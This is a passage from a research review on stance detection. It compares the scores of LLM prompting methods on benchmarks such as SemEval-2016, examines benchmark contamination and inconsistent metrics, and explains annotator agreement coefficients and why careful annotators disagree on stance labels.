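The gains also come almost entirely from one target, school closures, where Llama's score rose from 38.2 to 82.5 and Mistral's from 41.2 to 70.5. Averaged over the other three targets, SMART-D gained only 1.5 points with Gemini, 0.6 with Llama and 1.2 with Mistral. In one of the school tweets, the writer asks Florida's governor why his own offices are still closed if he wants schools open within a month. The gold label is *favor*, because the writer is mocking the plan to reopen. Any of the three models could easily read the tweet literally, and the plain prompt did produce *against*.

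Atheism shows a similar pattern on SemEval-2016, with gains of 6 to 11 points for all three models, while Gemini's score for Clinton fell by almost three. A person who favours atheism or school closures opposes something that most people speak of warmly, namely religion or open schools. A model that judges by tone will get the direction wrong on such targets, as GPT-3.5 did on atheism. Perhaps writing an explanation first makes a model relate the text to the target correctly. That would also explain why the two stronger models show no gain on P-Stance, where the targets are simply politicians.

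Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection*, tested two ways of prompting DeepSeek-V4 to reason. It scored 81.7 on SemEval-2016 and 81.3 on WT-WT when asked to think step by step, and 83.9 and 83.3 with a chain of prompts that supposes each label in turn and builds a case for it. Their full system, KIRP, adds facts from a knowledge graph and a trained classifier that takes the model's arguments as input. It scored 84.1 and 85.0, a gain of less than two points on each dataset. The results do not include a plain prompt, so they can't show how much reasoning itself contributed. Changing the model made more difference than adding KIRP. GPT-3.5, also prompted to think step by step, scored 72.1 on SemEval-2016, almost ten points below DeepSeek-V4.

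A method can raise the average score while making one kind of error more common and another less common. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, tried 15 methods, including debate, self-reflection and Wikipedia searches, on 187 SemEval tweets that require a lot of inference. When prompts encouraged indirect inference, models gave fewer wrong *neither* answers but more often assigned a stance where there was none. Prompts that urged caution had the opposite effect.

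A second model can also be used to find errors instead of preventing them. In *B-CARE*, Sabbaghan and Caragea (2026) had Llama rate the evidence for every label from 0 to 3 without seeing the first model's answer. They flagged answers for which another label had more support. Checking the most suspicious 20 percent of answers by hand would catch 41 percent of the errors on average. Using the first model's own confidence would catch nearly as many, 37 percent, without a second model.

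### Why SemEval-2016 scores rarely compare

It is usually a mistake to compare a new SemEval-2016 score with an older one. Published scores vary widely even for one family of models. *CoreEval* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of contamination, also tested GPT-3.5 on these tweets. The table lists its result alongside others for GPT-3.5 or the ChatGPT of early 2023, which was built on the same series.

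| Reported by | Prompt | Targets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabbaghan and colleagues, quoting earlier work | plain | five | 59.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | plain, mean of three wordings | five | 65.7 |
| Huang and colleagues | step by step | six | 72.1 |
| Aiyappa and colleagues, January 2023 version | plain | three | 78.7 |

Differences in prompts account for some of this spread, but probably not all of it. Sabbaghan and colleagues also quote a step-by-step score of 63.2, apparently for GPT-3.5, which is nine points below Huang and colleagues' score. On atheism alone, Sabbaghan and colleagues quote a plain-prompt score of 58.3, whereas Garg and Caragea got 24.9.

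One cause is the choice of targets. Aiyappa and colleagues use Clinton, the feminist movement and abortion, to match the December 2022 study. Sabbaghan and Caragea use the five Task A targets. Huang and colleagues add Trump and give results for all six, although they describe the dataset as having four topics. Cruickshank and Ng list 2,814 SemEval tweets for the five Task A targets, but the test set has only 1,249, so more than half of their items must be training tweets. They compare their results with a baseline of 0.69, which is the organisers' score on the test set.

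How the scores are averaged matters just as much. The organisers' word classifier has a pooled F-avg of 69.0 on Task A and a mean of 58.0 over the five targets. The mean is 61.9 without climate and 60.8 over only the three targets in Aiyappa and colleagues' test. All four scores come from the same answers, yet their 11-point range is larger than the gain from any of the multi-step methods on this dataset.

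Papers use similar names for scores that treat neutral texts differently. Aiyappa and colleagues use "macro-F" for the mean over *favor* and *against*, which is F-avg, whereas Li and colleagues use "macro-F1" for the mean over all three labels. In a single paper, Niu and Zhang report F-avg for SemEval-2016 and P-Stance but macro-F1 or accuracy for VAST. For these reasons, a comparison between a plain prompt and a new method is more informative when the same researchers test both on the same tweets than when the scores are copied from different papers.

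### ChatGPT's rise between versions

The labelled SemEval-2016 tweets have been on the web since 2016, and companies train language models on enormous amounts of web text, so a model's training data may already include the test items. Aiyappa and colleagues distinguish contamination with both the texts and their labels from contamination with the texts alone. They also worried about a newer source of contamination. OpenAI was updating ChatGPT partly with material from its users' conversations, so researchers who tested it might be adding the test items to its training data.

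Researchers in the December 2022 study had entered the SemEval and P-Stance test tweets into ChatGPT, so Aiyappa and colleagues could look for this effect by repeating the test with the same prompt on two later versions. The table shows the F-avg scores.

| ChatGPT version | Clinton | Feminist movement | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| late 2022 | 78.0 | 72.6 | 59.3 |
| 30 January 2023 | 86.9 | 80.8 | 68.3 |
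| 13 February 2023 | 81.9 | 72.0 | 61.7 |

Scores rose by between 8 and 9 points on every target from the first version to the second. Either leakage or an ordinary improvement in the model would explain the rise. Aiyappa and colleagues argue against the second explanation. They say that OpenAI's updates at the time mostly made ChatGPT more restricted and that users had begun to find it less impressive, though they admit that this impression is largely anecdotal. They also say that their result neither proves nor disproves leakage.

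The February scores make leakage seem less likely as the cause of the rise. If the model had absorbed the test tweets by January, it should still have retained them two weeks later, but most of the gain had disappeared. Aiyappa and colleagues suggest that the newer version may have lost older material or begun to give more diplomatic answers. They also changed their procedure, from entering many tweets in one chat session in January, where earlier tweets could influence later answers, to opening a new session for each tweet in February. The P-Stance results don't support leakage either. The December study had also exposed that dataset, but its average F-avg rose by only 0.3 points between the first version and February.

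The starting score is also uncertain, because the December 2022 paper reports two F1 measures that appear to have the same definition but have different values. Aiyappa and colleagues had to guess which was which. They ran each query only once, so they could not estimate how much the scores vary by chance.

Comparing versions of ChatGPT could not have revealed the more obvious kind of leak. If the labelled SemEval file was in the original training data, the first version would already have been trained on it. The tweet that Aiyappa and colleagues print ends with the tag "#SemST", which the benchmark's creators appear to have added. A model that had memorised the file could use such a tag to identify the tweet's source. Some newer benchmarks include a unique string so that developers can filter the test out of their training data and others can check whether they did.

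### Rewriting the test, and leaking it on purpose

Zhao and colleagues addressed the problem by changing the tweets. Their method, CoreEval, picks out the people and things a tweet mentions and looks up recent events involving them in a large database of world news. It then uses a language model to add the new facts to the tweet, aiming to keep its stance, and checks the label in a further step. The news is from after all the open models they tested were released, so none of these models could have been trained on the rewritten tweets.

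All eleven models did worse on the rewritten stance data, with macro-F1 falling by 10 to 25 points. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell the most, from 74.0 to 48.8, and GPT-3.5 fell from 65.7 to 49.3. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen the original tweets, or that the new material may have made the stances harder to read, since the way people express opinions changes with events.

Another of their results suggests that the second explanation matters a great deal. They rewrote four other datasets in the same way, and on one of them, which tests whether models can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, every model improved by 7 to 14 points. Contamination can't make a model better at sentences it has never seen, so the rewriting must have changed how hard the task was. It could have made the stance task harder by a similar amount, since they prompted for "really complex and difficult"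 sentences. Wrong labels are a less likely explanation, because five researchers checked a sample of 50 and found that 96 percent of the stance labels matched the new text.

Their other experiment measures how much a leak could raise scores. They trained eight open models with 6 to 14 billion parameters on the SemEval test tweets with the gold labels, and macro-F1 rose by between 19 and 38 points. Much of that gain comes from learning the task, which a model could do from the training tweets, so they also compared models trained on the training set alone with models trained on both sets. The models trained on both scored 5 to 12 points higher.

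Training on the tweets without their labels changed the stance scores by at most 0.4 points in either direction. If this holds for ChatGPT, the unlabelled tweets that researchers pasted in during December 2022 had little effect on its scores, and a rise of nearly nine points must have another cause. But the training was milder than in the test with labels, because Zhao and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model, ten times lower. OpenAI's trainers may also have ranked ChatGPT's replies to such prompts, which would have given it something close to labels.

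A leak worth 5 to 12 points would exceed most of the differences that papers report on SemEval-2016. It should matter less when researchers compare two prompts for the same model, because the training data is the same for both. SMART-D's gain is therefore more trustworthy than its absolute scores. The best prompted systems of 2026 score 82 to 84, within the range of about 80 to 93 that the eight open models reached after training on the test answers, so their scores don't rule out a leak.

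On WT-WT, Huang and colleagues report scores of 78.6 for GPT-3.5 and 81.3 for DeepSeek-V4, both thinking step by step and without training examples. The human expert scored 73.6 on the health mergers. The models' higher scores are surprising because WT-WT has unusual labelling conventions. The models may already have seen labelled examples. The model and expert scores may also have been averaged differently or come from different samples of tweets.

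Newly collected data offers a rough check for leakage. Huang and colleagues built a dataset of Japanese tweets about subjects such as tariffs and the release of wastewater into the sea. With the same kind of prompt, DeepSeek-V4 scored 71.9 on it, about ten points less than on either older dataset. Leakage would produce such a gap, but so might the change of language and subject. DeepSeek-V4's improvement over GPT-3.5 on each dataset is a better clue. With step-by-step prompts, it gained 9.7 points on SemEval-2016 and only 3.3 on the new tweets, as expected if the newer model had seen more of the old test. But it gained just 2.7 on WT-WT, although that dataset has been public since 2020. With the prompts that argue for each label in turn, it gained 4.0 points on SemEval-2016 and 2.5 on each of the other two.

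## How annotator agreement is measured and what the datasets report

A model's accuracy is its rate of agreement with the gold labels, so it helps to know how often people agree with those labels and with each other. Dataset papers usually report one agreement figure, but these figures are hard to compare because researchers use different measures and sometimes leave out the answers that cause the most disagreement.

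### Raw agreement

Raw agreement can vary widely depending on how it is counted. For Mawqif-XT, Albalawi and colleagues report that all three annotators chose the same stance label for 62.95 percent of the tweets, and that at least two did for 95.58 percent.

Two more figures follow from these. When two annotators agree and the third does not, only one of the three possible pairs agrees. Average pairwise agreement across all tweets is 74 percent. On a tweet with this kind of split, two thirds of the annotators chose the majority label. The average share choosing the majority label across all tweets is 86 percent. A researcher could truthfully report agreement of 63, 74, 86 or 96 percent from the same answers.

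Most coefficients start from pairwise agreement. For one item with n annotators, of whom n_k chose label k, it is:

pairwise agreement = Σ n_k(n_k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

### Correcting for chance

Two annotators would sometimes agree even if they answered without reading. The usual coefficients subtract an estimate of this:

coefficient = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed pairwise agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The coefficients differ in how they estimate P_e. Below, p_k is the share of all answers that are label k, and K is the number of labels.

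- **Cohen's kappa** compares two annotators. P_e = Σ a_k × b_k, where a_k and b_k are the shares of label k in each annotator's answers.
- **Fleiss' kappa** handles more annotators by pooling their answers. P_e = Σ p_k².
- **Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is observed disagreement and D_e is expected disagreement. For unordered labels it nearly equals Fleiss' kappa. It also works when some answers are missing, and it can treat a mix-up of *favor* and *neither* as milder than one of *favor* and *against*.
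- **Gwet's AC1** uses P_e = Σ p_k(1 − p_k) / (K − 1).

Suppose annotators A and B label 100 tweets about an unpopular target.

| | B: against | B: favor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: against | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| A: favor | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 92 of the 100 tweets, so observed agreement (P_o) is 0.92. For Cohen's kappa, the agreement expected by chance (P_e) is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.887, which gives a kappa of 0.29. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are also 0.29. For AC1, P_e is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06, or 0.113, and the coefficient is 0.91. If the two labels had been equally common, all four coefficients would have been 0.84 at the same observed agreement.

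The kappas and alpha assume that guessers use each label as often as the annotators actually did. Two such guessers would choose *against* nearly every time and agree on about 89 tweets, so agreeing on 92 is only slightly better than chance. AC1 assumes that annotators guess only on some items and that, when they do, they pick every label with equal probability. Its estimate of how much they guessed is lower when their answers are lopsided.

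The low kappa reflects a real problem, although researchers often call it a paradox. At least one annotator chose *favor* for ten of the tweets, but both chose it for only two. If A's answers were the gold labels and B were a model, B would have an accuracy of 92 percent and an F1 of 33 for *favor*. AC1 describes agreement on the typical tweet well, but kappa is more informative for anyone who cares about the rare label.

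In *When Annotators Agree but Labels Disagree*, Zhang (2026) preferred AC1 because kappa is sensitive to skewed labels. Three graduate students labelled 60 texts for each of five targets from existing benchmarks. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, calculated from the raw agreement and AC1 that Zhang reports.

| Target | Number of labels | Raw agreement | AC1 | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
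| Joe Biden | 2 | 93.2% | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Legalization of abortion | 2 | 89.3% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Anthony Fauci | 3 | 70.6% | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Climate change is a real concern | 2 | 70.8% | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| School closures | 3 | 47.2% | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The annotators agreed about as well on climate change as on Fauci when measured by AC1, but climate change had the lowest agreement of the five targets when measured by kappa. Nearly four fifths of the climate answers were the same label, so people guessing at random, but using each label as often as the annotators did, would have agreed 66 percent of the time.

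Another remedy for skewed labels is "prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa". For a yes-or-no question, it only rescales raw agreement (P_o) to 2 × P_o − 1. Mohanty, Sabadyn and colleagues (2026) used it in *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage*, where annotators marked which of nine topics each article covered. They chose it over kappa because most topics were absent from most articles. Their average of 0.71 contains the same information as their raw agreement of 85.7 percent.

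### What the SemEval-2016 figure means

Mohammad and colleagues measured agreement on the SemEval tweets by calculating the share of annotators who chose the majority label for each tweet, then averaging over tweets. The average was 73.1 percent for all the annotated tweets and 81.85 percent for those that passed the 60 percent rule. Because the gold label is the majority label, a randomly chosen annotator's answer matches it about 82 percent of the time on the tweets that passed. A new annotator would probably match it slightly less often, since the original annotators' own votes helped to decide the label.

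Zhang wrongly describes the 73 percent as pairwise agreement and wrongly limits it to tweets that had passed the filter. The second error may come from the wording of the dataset paper, where Mohammad and colleagues say they discarded all the answers of workers who did badly on the check questions, and that agreement on the "remaining stance responses" was about 73.11 percent. At that stage they had not yet dropped any tweets for low agreement. In the competition paper, they state explicitly that 73.1 percent is for the complete annotated set.

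Pairwise agreement is lower than the majority share unless everyone agrees. If five of eight workers choose *against* and three choose *neither*, the majority share is 62.5 percent, but only 13 of the 28 pairs agree (46 percent). If every tweet had eight answers, a majority share of 81.85 percent would imply pairwise agreement of between 65 and 74 percent. So 73 percent could be close to the pairwise figure for the filtered tweets, but that would be a coincidence.

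This range corresponds to a Fleiss' kappa between about 0.45 and 0.6 for the filtered tweets, if the workers chose the three labels in about the same proportions as the gold labels. Researchers could compute the exact value from the individual answers that Mohammad provides.

The majority share also makes poor annotation look better than it is. If eight people chose among three labels at random, the majority share would average 51 percent, because at least three of them always pick the same label. The 60 percent rule would keep about a quarter of their tweets and raise the average to 66 percent, a gain of 15 points from filtering alone.

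The real increase in stance agreement was about nine points. Workers were also asked what each tweet's opinion was about, and agreement on that question rose only from 66.2 to 68.9 percent. If the filter had mainly removed garbled tweets and careless work, that agreement would probably have risen more. This suggests that much of the nine-point rise comes from selecting tweets by their stance votes, although the stance of some tweets may be hard to judge even when it is clear what the opinion is about.

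### Figures from the other datasets

Some recent datasets report much higher agreement. *A Context-Aware Dataset for Stance Detection in Bioethical Controversies on Reddit* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents BioStance, which contains 39,600 posts and comments labelled by crowd workers. *A Challenge Dataset and Effective Models for Conversational Stance Detection* (Niu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents MT-CSD, a dataset of labelled Reddit conversations about Trump, Biden, Bitcoin and two of Elon Musk's companies. *MT2-CSD* (2025) describes another conversational dataset. For *DualDet* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), annotators with domain knowledge labelled the stances of 22,906 Twitter users.

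Agreement was much lower in a study of online group discussions. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, asked four graduate students whether statements from the discussions supported, opposed or were neutral about a proposal. All four agreed on only 15 of the 40 statements.

| Dataset | Coefficient | Value | Raw agreement | What the coefficient covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
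| WT-WT, between annotators | Cohen's kappa | 0.67 | | four labels |
| WT-WT, expert and gold label | Cohen's kappa | 0.88 | | 3,000 tweets |
| VAST | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.43 | 75% | topics supplied to workers |
| P-Stance | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | | three labels |
| P-Stance | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.81 | | *favor* and *against* |
| Mawqif-XT | Fleiss' kappa | 0.56 | 74% | three labels |
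| ZS-CSD | Cohen's kappa | 0.83 | | conversation–target pairs |
| MT-CSD | kappa | 0.83 | 76% | *favor* and *against* |
| MT2-CSD | kappa | 0.74 | 82% | *favor* and *against* |
| DualDet | Cohen's kappa | 0.90–0.92 | 84% | *favor* and *against* |
| BioStance | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.82 | 91% | three labels |
| War news (Mohanty and colleagues) | Cohen's kappa | 0.77 | 86% | 150 sentences |
| Group discussions | Fleiss' kappa | 0.40 | | 40 statements |

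Agreement on datasets that combine text with images falls within this range. *Multimodal Multi-turn Conversation Stance Detection* (2024) reports kappas of 0.68 to 0.81 for its three targets, and *Multi-modal Stance Detection* (2024) reports 0.69 to 0.75 for five datasets. The second paper compares its scores with WT-WT's 0.67 to support the quality of its labels, but this is weak evidence because the two sets of annotators labelled different material.

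The two WT-WT figures differ partly because a gold label is more stable than one person's answer. If two annotators each depart from the gold labels on a different 10 percent of the tweets, each matches the gold labels on 90 percent of the tweets but matches the other annotator on only 80 percent. Conforti and colleagues say that 0.88 is well above the agreement in earlier crowdsourced datasets, for which they quote 63.7 to 79.7 percent. The 0.67 between annotators would be a better starting point for a comparison, but it is corrected for chance, while those percentages are raw agreement.

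VAST's alpha covers only the labels that people gave for the topics supplied to them, not the randomly paired *neutral* examples. Allaway and McKeown found that disagreement mostly arose when workers inferred a stance on a topic that was too general or only loosely relevant, such as "everyone". VAST's alpha and percentage agreement are also hard to reconcile. With *pro* and *con* about equally common, pairwise agreement of 75 percent should give an alpha of about 0.5, so the percentage may be another kind of raw agreement.

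### Why agreement varies so much

Many of the high agreement values result from how neutral texts are treated. When Li and colleagues left *none* out of the calculation for P-Stance, average alpha rose from 0.60 to 0.81, with the same workers and the same definitions of the other two labels. In Mawqif-XT, 66 percent of the disagreements were between *none* and one of the two sides. Annotators evidently find it easier to tell support from opposition than to decide whether a text takes a side.

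Niu, Yang and colleagues followed P-Stance in computing kappa from *favor* and *against* only. For Biden, they report a kappa of 0.96 but raw agreement of 71 percent. Correcting for chance can only lower a figure below 100 percent, so the two numbers cannot describe the same set of answers. (BioStance has a smaller discrepancy of this kind, with an alpha of 0.96 and raw agreement of 95.15 percent for clinical trials.)

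The DualDet figures above 0.9 also exclude the *none* label. The two annotators agreed on 84 percent of users. If their answers were distributed like the final labels, kappa over all three labels would be about 0.74. That is good agreement, but no better than in several other datasets.

Annotators also agree more when they have learnt the same rules. Li and colleagues discarded all the work of anyone who mislabelled more than a quarter of the check items, so they had to relabel over 20 percent of the data. The economists who labelled WT-WT worked from guidelines written after a pilot round, and the DualDet annotators had to pass a trial that senior colleagues reviewed. These measures reduce carelessness, but annotators also learn to settle doubtful cases in the same way, which raises agreement without making those cases any clearer.

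For many users, DualDet's annotators also considered which accounts the user followed, as TwiUSD's annotators did. This rule probably raised agreement, because two annotators who apply it will tend to agree even when it points to the wrong stance.

The meaning of an agreement coefficient also depends on whether annotators discussed the items first. The DualDet annotators worked without communicating, so their kappa measures agreement between independent judgements. Ding and colleagues had a panel discuss the disagreements in ZS-CSD, which is a sensible way to settle the final labels. A coefficient computed after such a discussion, or from annotators who had already talked through the items, would partly measure how well they had persuaded each other.

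The texts and targets can affect agreement just as much. Zhang's annotators used the same three labels for two targets from COVID-19-Stance, but their kappa was 0.50 for Fauci and 0.20 for school closures. Since the annotators were the same, the gap must come mostly from the targets or the sampled tweets. Zhang attributes it to targets that combine several issues.

Some of the disagreement among Zhang's annotators about climate may have a simpler cause, which is that they had to choose *favor* or *against* even for tweets that take no side. More than a third of SemEval's climate tweets have the gold label *neither*.

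WT-WT also suggests that agreement depends on the texts. Its annotators disagreed more about the CVS–Aetna and Cigna–Express Scripts mergers than about the other two health mergers. The eleven systems that Conforti and colleagues tested also did worst on those two, with average macro-F1 scores of 53.1 and 50.5, compared with about 62 on each of the others. Noisier gold labels would also lower the scores, so these results don't prove that the tweets themselves were harder.

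Agreement on the group discussions was low, probably in part because Goyal and colleagues sampled statements at random. Most of the Twitter benchmarks began with searches for hashtags or keywords, which find more texts that are clearly about the target. The students also confused neighbouring labels more often than they confused support with opposition, since Krippendorff's alpha for ordered labels was 0.56, compared with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.40. Both values are imprecise, though, because they are based on only 40 statements.

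Dropping hard items can raise agreement, but a dataset can reach high agreement without doing so. Huang, Dai and colleagues kept the comments that their annotators disagreed about and still report an average alpha of 0.82. Expertise does not guarantee high agreement either. BioStance's crowd workers agreed more than WT-WT's economists, though the tasks were too different to show which group labelled more carefully.

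### Agreement and the quality of labels

When agreement is high, other people with the same instructions and training would probably produce similar labels, so a model's score would not depend much on who did the labelling. But annotators can agree on a label that misrepresents the author's stance. SemEval's rule on echoed praise, for example, can lead every annotator to label a tweet *favor* even when its author disagrees with the quotation.

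Low agreement is harder to interpret, because careless annotators and ambiguous texts both lower the coefficient. Collecting more answers helps if the annotators are careless, since occasional slips by different people tend to cancel out. If a text supports two readings, more answers only give a more precise estimate of how many people prefer each one. The majority label may then be stable but no more correct than the alternative.

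An average also doesn't show how disagreement is spread across items. SemEval's 82 percent could result from nearly every tweet having one or two dissenters among its eight workers, or from half the tweets being unanimous and the other half splitting five to three. In the second case, half of the gold labels would depend on a single vote, because one more dissenter would have removed the tweet from the benchmark.

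## Why careful annotators give different labels

Careful annotators agree on nearly every text in which the author states a stance outright, and differ mostly when they have to infer one. Joseph and colleagues, who compared tweets with survey answers, had two people label each tweet and rate their own confidence. The annotators were to choose "very confident" only if the text made the stance explicit. When both chose it, they almost always gave the same label, whatever the target. Neither chose it for 61 percent of the lockdown tweets, and Krippendorff's alpha for those tweets was only 0.40.

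The annotators were researchers on the project, so carelessness probably explains little of the disagreement. Many of these tweets show label ambiguity, where careful readers can defend different labels and none is clearly right. A label error, by contrast, is a gold label that careful readers would agree is wrong.

### Allies and rivals

Suppose the target is Donald Trump and the tweet is "I hate Kamala Harris". *Explicit Stance Detection in the Political Domain* (Caceres-Wright, Udhayasankar et al., 2024) points out that the best label depends on the date. During the 2024 presidential campaign, when Harris was Trump's opponent, an annotator could reasonably choose *favor*. Before the 2020 election, the same words could have come from a Democrat who disliked Trump and wanted someone else to win the nomination. A cautious annotator might choose *neither* in both years, because some people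 dislike both politicians.

Guidelines rarely specify how strongly a text must suggest a stance before an annotator assigns that label. SemEval's questionnaire, for example, asked only which stance was most likely. One annotator may choose a side whenever it seems slightly more likely than not, while another may want to be nearly certain.

Joseph and colleagues let their annotators infer, for example, that a person who supports masks probably supports vaccines too. They also treated opposition to Trump as support for Biden, except perhaps when the critic was obviously conservative. Rules like these help annotators agree, but they also make the labels depend on assumptions about which opinions go together.

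### Weak support or no stance

Careful annotators could disagree about an invented comment on school closures, "Maybe they should have kept schools shut a bit longer." One could choose *favor* because the writer leans toward closures, and another could choose *neither* because the writer hardly commits to anything. Huang and colleagues read the BioStance comments that had divided their annotators and found that words like "maybe" and "should" were one source of disagreement.

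This boundary also causes much of the disagreement in other datasets, as Albalawi and colleagues found with Mawqif-XT. Conforti and colleagues report that the economists who labelled WT-WT most often disagreed about *support* and *comment*. Those labels concern whether a merger will happen, but the difficulty is similar, because a tweet that discusses a merger's effects can seem to take the merger for granted.

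Annotators can also choose the same middle label for different reasons. Goyal and colleagues gave their annotators one option for statements that were neutral, unclear or mixed. An annotator who thought the speaker had mixed views and one who could not follow the statement would both have chosen it, and their labels would have counted as agreement.

### Irony and quotation

An ironic text can plausibly be labelled *favour*, *against* or *none*. *Thakaa at StanceEval-2026* (2026), which describes an Arabic stance detection system, discusses a tweet joking that "in the era of women's empowerment, they will not do anything to you". Three language models gave it three different labels for the target "women's empowerment", and the gold label is *none*. The writer might be mocking women's empowerment, mocking the people who complain about it, or just using a familiar phrase. An annotator who recognises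 the joke still has to decide which of these the writer meant.

People also disagree about whether a text is sarcastic. The Mawqif-XT annotators marked sarcasm separately from stance, and all three gave the same answer for 80 percent of the tweets. Fleiss' kappa was 0.53, slightly lower than for stance. A reader who misses the sarcasm may choose *favor* where another chooses *against*, which is a more serious disagreement than one about *neither*. In *AlignSurvey* (2025), three social-science researchers labelled 644 pieces of dialogue, and their remaining disagreements came mainly from sarcastic or ambivalent statements and from specialist jargon.

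Annotators can also disagree about tweets that quote someone else. Suppose a tweet consists only of the headline "Senator says feminism has gone too far". Under SemEval's rule on echoed opinions, the label for the feminist movement is *against*. An annotator who overlooks that rule could reasonably choose *neither*, since the person tweeting may have shared the headline in agreement, in anger or as news.

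Training can make annotators' decisions more consistent. For *TikStance* (2026), a dataset of political conversations on TikTok, twelve annotators attended a session that covered sarcasm, quotations, emojis and partisan slogans.

### Missing context and background knowledge

Some sentences are clear in conversation but ambiguous on their own. *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (Luo, Card and Jurafsky, 2020) uses 2,050 statements extracted from news articles. Eight people judged whether each statement agreed that global warming is a serious concern. They gave all three possible labels to "The global warming debate is over." A climate scientist who says this probably means that the evidence is conclusive, while a sceptic may mean that the alarm has been discredited.

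Another statement that received all three labels said that global warming "would open stretches of the Arctic Ocean to shipping and drilling". An environmentalist could say this as a warning, or an oil company could say it with hope. Luo and colleagues suggest that the stance of such statements depends on who is speaking and what they are replying to. Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.54 to 0.64 over five rounds of labelling.

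Joseph, Friedland and colleagues (2017), in *ConStance*, tested the effect of showing annotators more than the text. One tweet from the 2016 presidential campaign reads "Settling in for #debatenight Hoping to hear an adult conversation". It takes no obvious side, but its author's profile mentions enjoying Hillary Clinton. In another case, the clue is a profile picture of Pepe the Frog, a cartoon that the American far right had adopted as a symbol. The picture helps only annotators who recognise the symbol.

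For the experiment, crowd workers labelled 562 political tweets in six versions. They saw the tweet alone or with one of the following:

- the author's name and picture
- the author's full profile
- the author's two previous tweets
- the author's two previous political tweets
- the party with which the author had registered to vote

At least three workers labelled each version of each tweet. All six versions received the same majority label for only 43 percent of the tweets.

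This figure may overstate the effect of context. Within each version, an average of 82 to 88 percent of workers chose the majority label. With three workers per tweet, this means that they split two to one on nearly half of the tweets. A new group of workers would often have reached a different majority on those tweets, even with the same information. A rough calculation suggests that the six labels would have matched for only about 40 to 55 percent of the tweets even if context had no effect.

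The kinds of labels workers chose are better evidence. The researchers fitted a statistical model to all the answers to estimate each author's stance and how each version distorted the labels. Workers who saw only the tweet, or the tweet and a profile, often answered "neutral" for authors the model placed on a side. Workers who saw the author's party often picked a side for authors the model classified as neutral. After reading 90 of the disputed tweets, the researchers concluded that workers who knew the party were often wrong because they paid too little attention to the text.

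Whether a "neutral" answer is wrong depends on whether the label describes the author or the text. The 2017 study treated stance as a lasting property of the author, so "neutral" counted as an error if the author had a side that the tweet did not reveal. In a dataset whose labels describe the text, the same answer could be correct. If the instructions don't specify which to label, two annotators may disagree because one is judging the author and the other is judging the text.

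### The annotators' politics

An annotator's own politics can affect the labels, but the effects in the available studies are small. Luo and colleagues asked their 398 annotators which party they identified with. For a typical statement, Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other annotators to say that it agreed that global warming is a serious concern. If other annotators chose "agree" for 40 percent of the statements, Republicans would choose it for about 42 percent. The researchers had expected a difference in this direction, because people who doubt the problem may more readily think a statement exaggerates it, but the difference is too small to explain why some statements received all three labels.

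*Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026) reports a similar test in which Democrats, Republicans and independents annotated comments about regretting a COVID-19 vaccination. Party affected how they classified the subject of a comment, but had no detectable effect on whether they thought the writer was vaccinated or regretted the vaccination. Even when classifying the subject, Democrats and Republicans had a kappa of 0.51, about the same as the other two pairings. Party may therefore have slightly changed how often annotators used each category, but it was not the main reason they disagreed.

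Party may matter more when people give their own reactions. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026) studies how Americans with different political and social identities rate political images. It separates disagreement that better design could reduce, such as confusion over overlapping categories, from disagreement that reflects the annotators' identities, and notes that many cases involve both. Stance annotators instead judge what somebody else thinks. The two studies of text suggest that most of their disagreement has little to do with party, so clearer texts and instructions would probably help more than a politically balanced group of annotators.

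Instructions also differ between research teams, even for the same target. *Thakaa at StanceEval-2026* describes a 60-line set of rules based on patterns in one set of tweets about women driving. The rules included how to treat sarcasm, reversed hashtags, celebration and prayers. A system given these rules predicted another dataset's labels for the same target no better than it did with a minimal instruction. The rules may simply have been poor, but we would also expect this result if the two teams had handled doubtful tweets differently.

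### Targets with several parts

Some targets cover so many separate policies that a person can support one and oppose another. About 6 percent of the lockdown tweets that Joseph and colleagues labelled mentioned homeschooling, and most of those came from exhausted parents. One widely shared tweet said "Staying at home with kids is more stressful than going to work". A parent who shared it might still have supported lockdowns as a health measure. Joseph and colleagues suspect that stance labels will always be unreliable for such targets.

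Zhang calls this the projection problem. In Zhang's account, an annotator first judges each relevant part of the author's attitude and then compresses those judgements into one label. Two annotators can agree on every part and still choose different labels.

Zhang's main example is a tweet that begins "Climate change is real, but carbon tax will destroy the economy". The target is "climate change is a real concern". Suppose that accepting the science counts as +1 and opposing the policy counts as −1. An annotator who gives these parts weights w₁ and w₂ arrives at:

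overall stance = w₁ × (+1) + w₂ × (−1) = w₁ − w₂

An annotator who gives more weight to the science would choose *favor*, and one who gives more weight to the policy would choose *against*. Zhang imagines one annotator choosing *favor* and two choosing *against*, which would make the gold label *against*. The dissenter's answer would then look like a mistake, even though all three understood the tweet.

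Even when annotators agree on a label, it can also cover different views. Zhang gives the label *against* to both "Global warming is a HOAX!" and "Fix poverty first. Climate can wait." The first denies the science, while the second only denies that the problem is urgent.

The disagreement over the carbon tax tweet may instead come from how annotators read its target. The target is a claim, and an annotator who reads it literally could ignore the tax and choose *favor* because the author accepts that climate change is real. Another annotator might treat the target as shorthand for the whole climate movement and choose *against*. A clearer target could resolve this disagreement without asking annotators to judge science and policy separately.

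Zhang notes that SemEval's guidelines classed a tweeter who partly supports and partly opposes a target as "neutral", a label the organisers later merged into *neither*.

### Zhang's experiment

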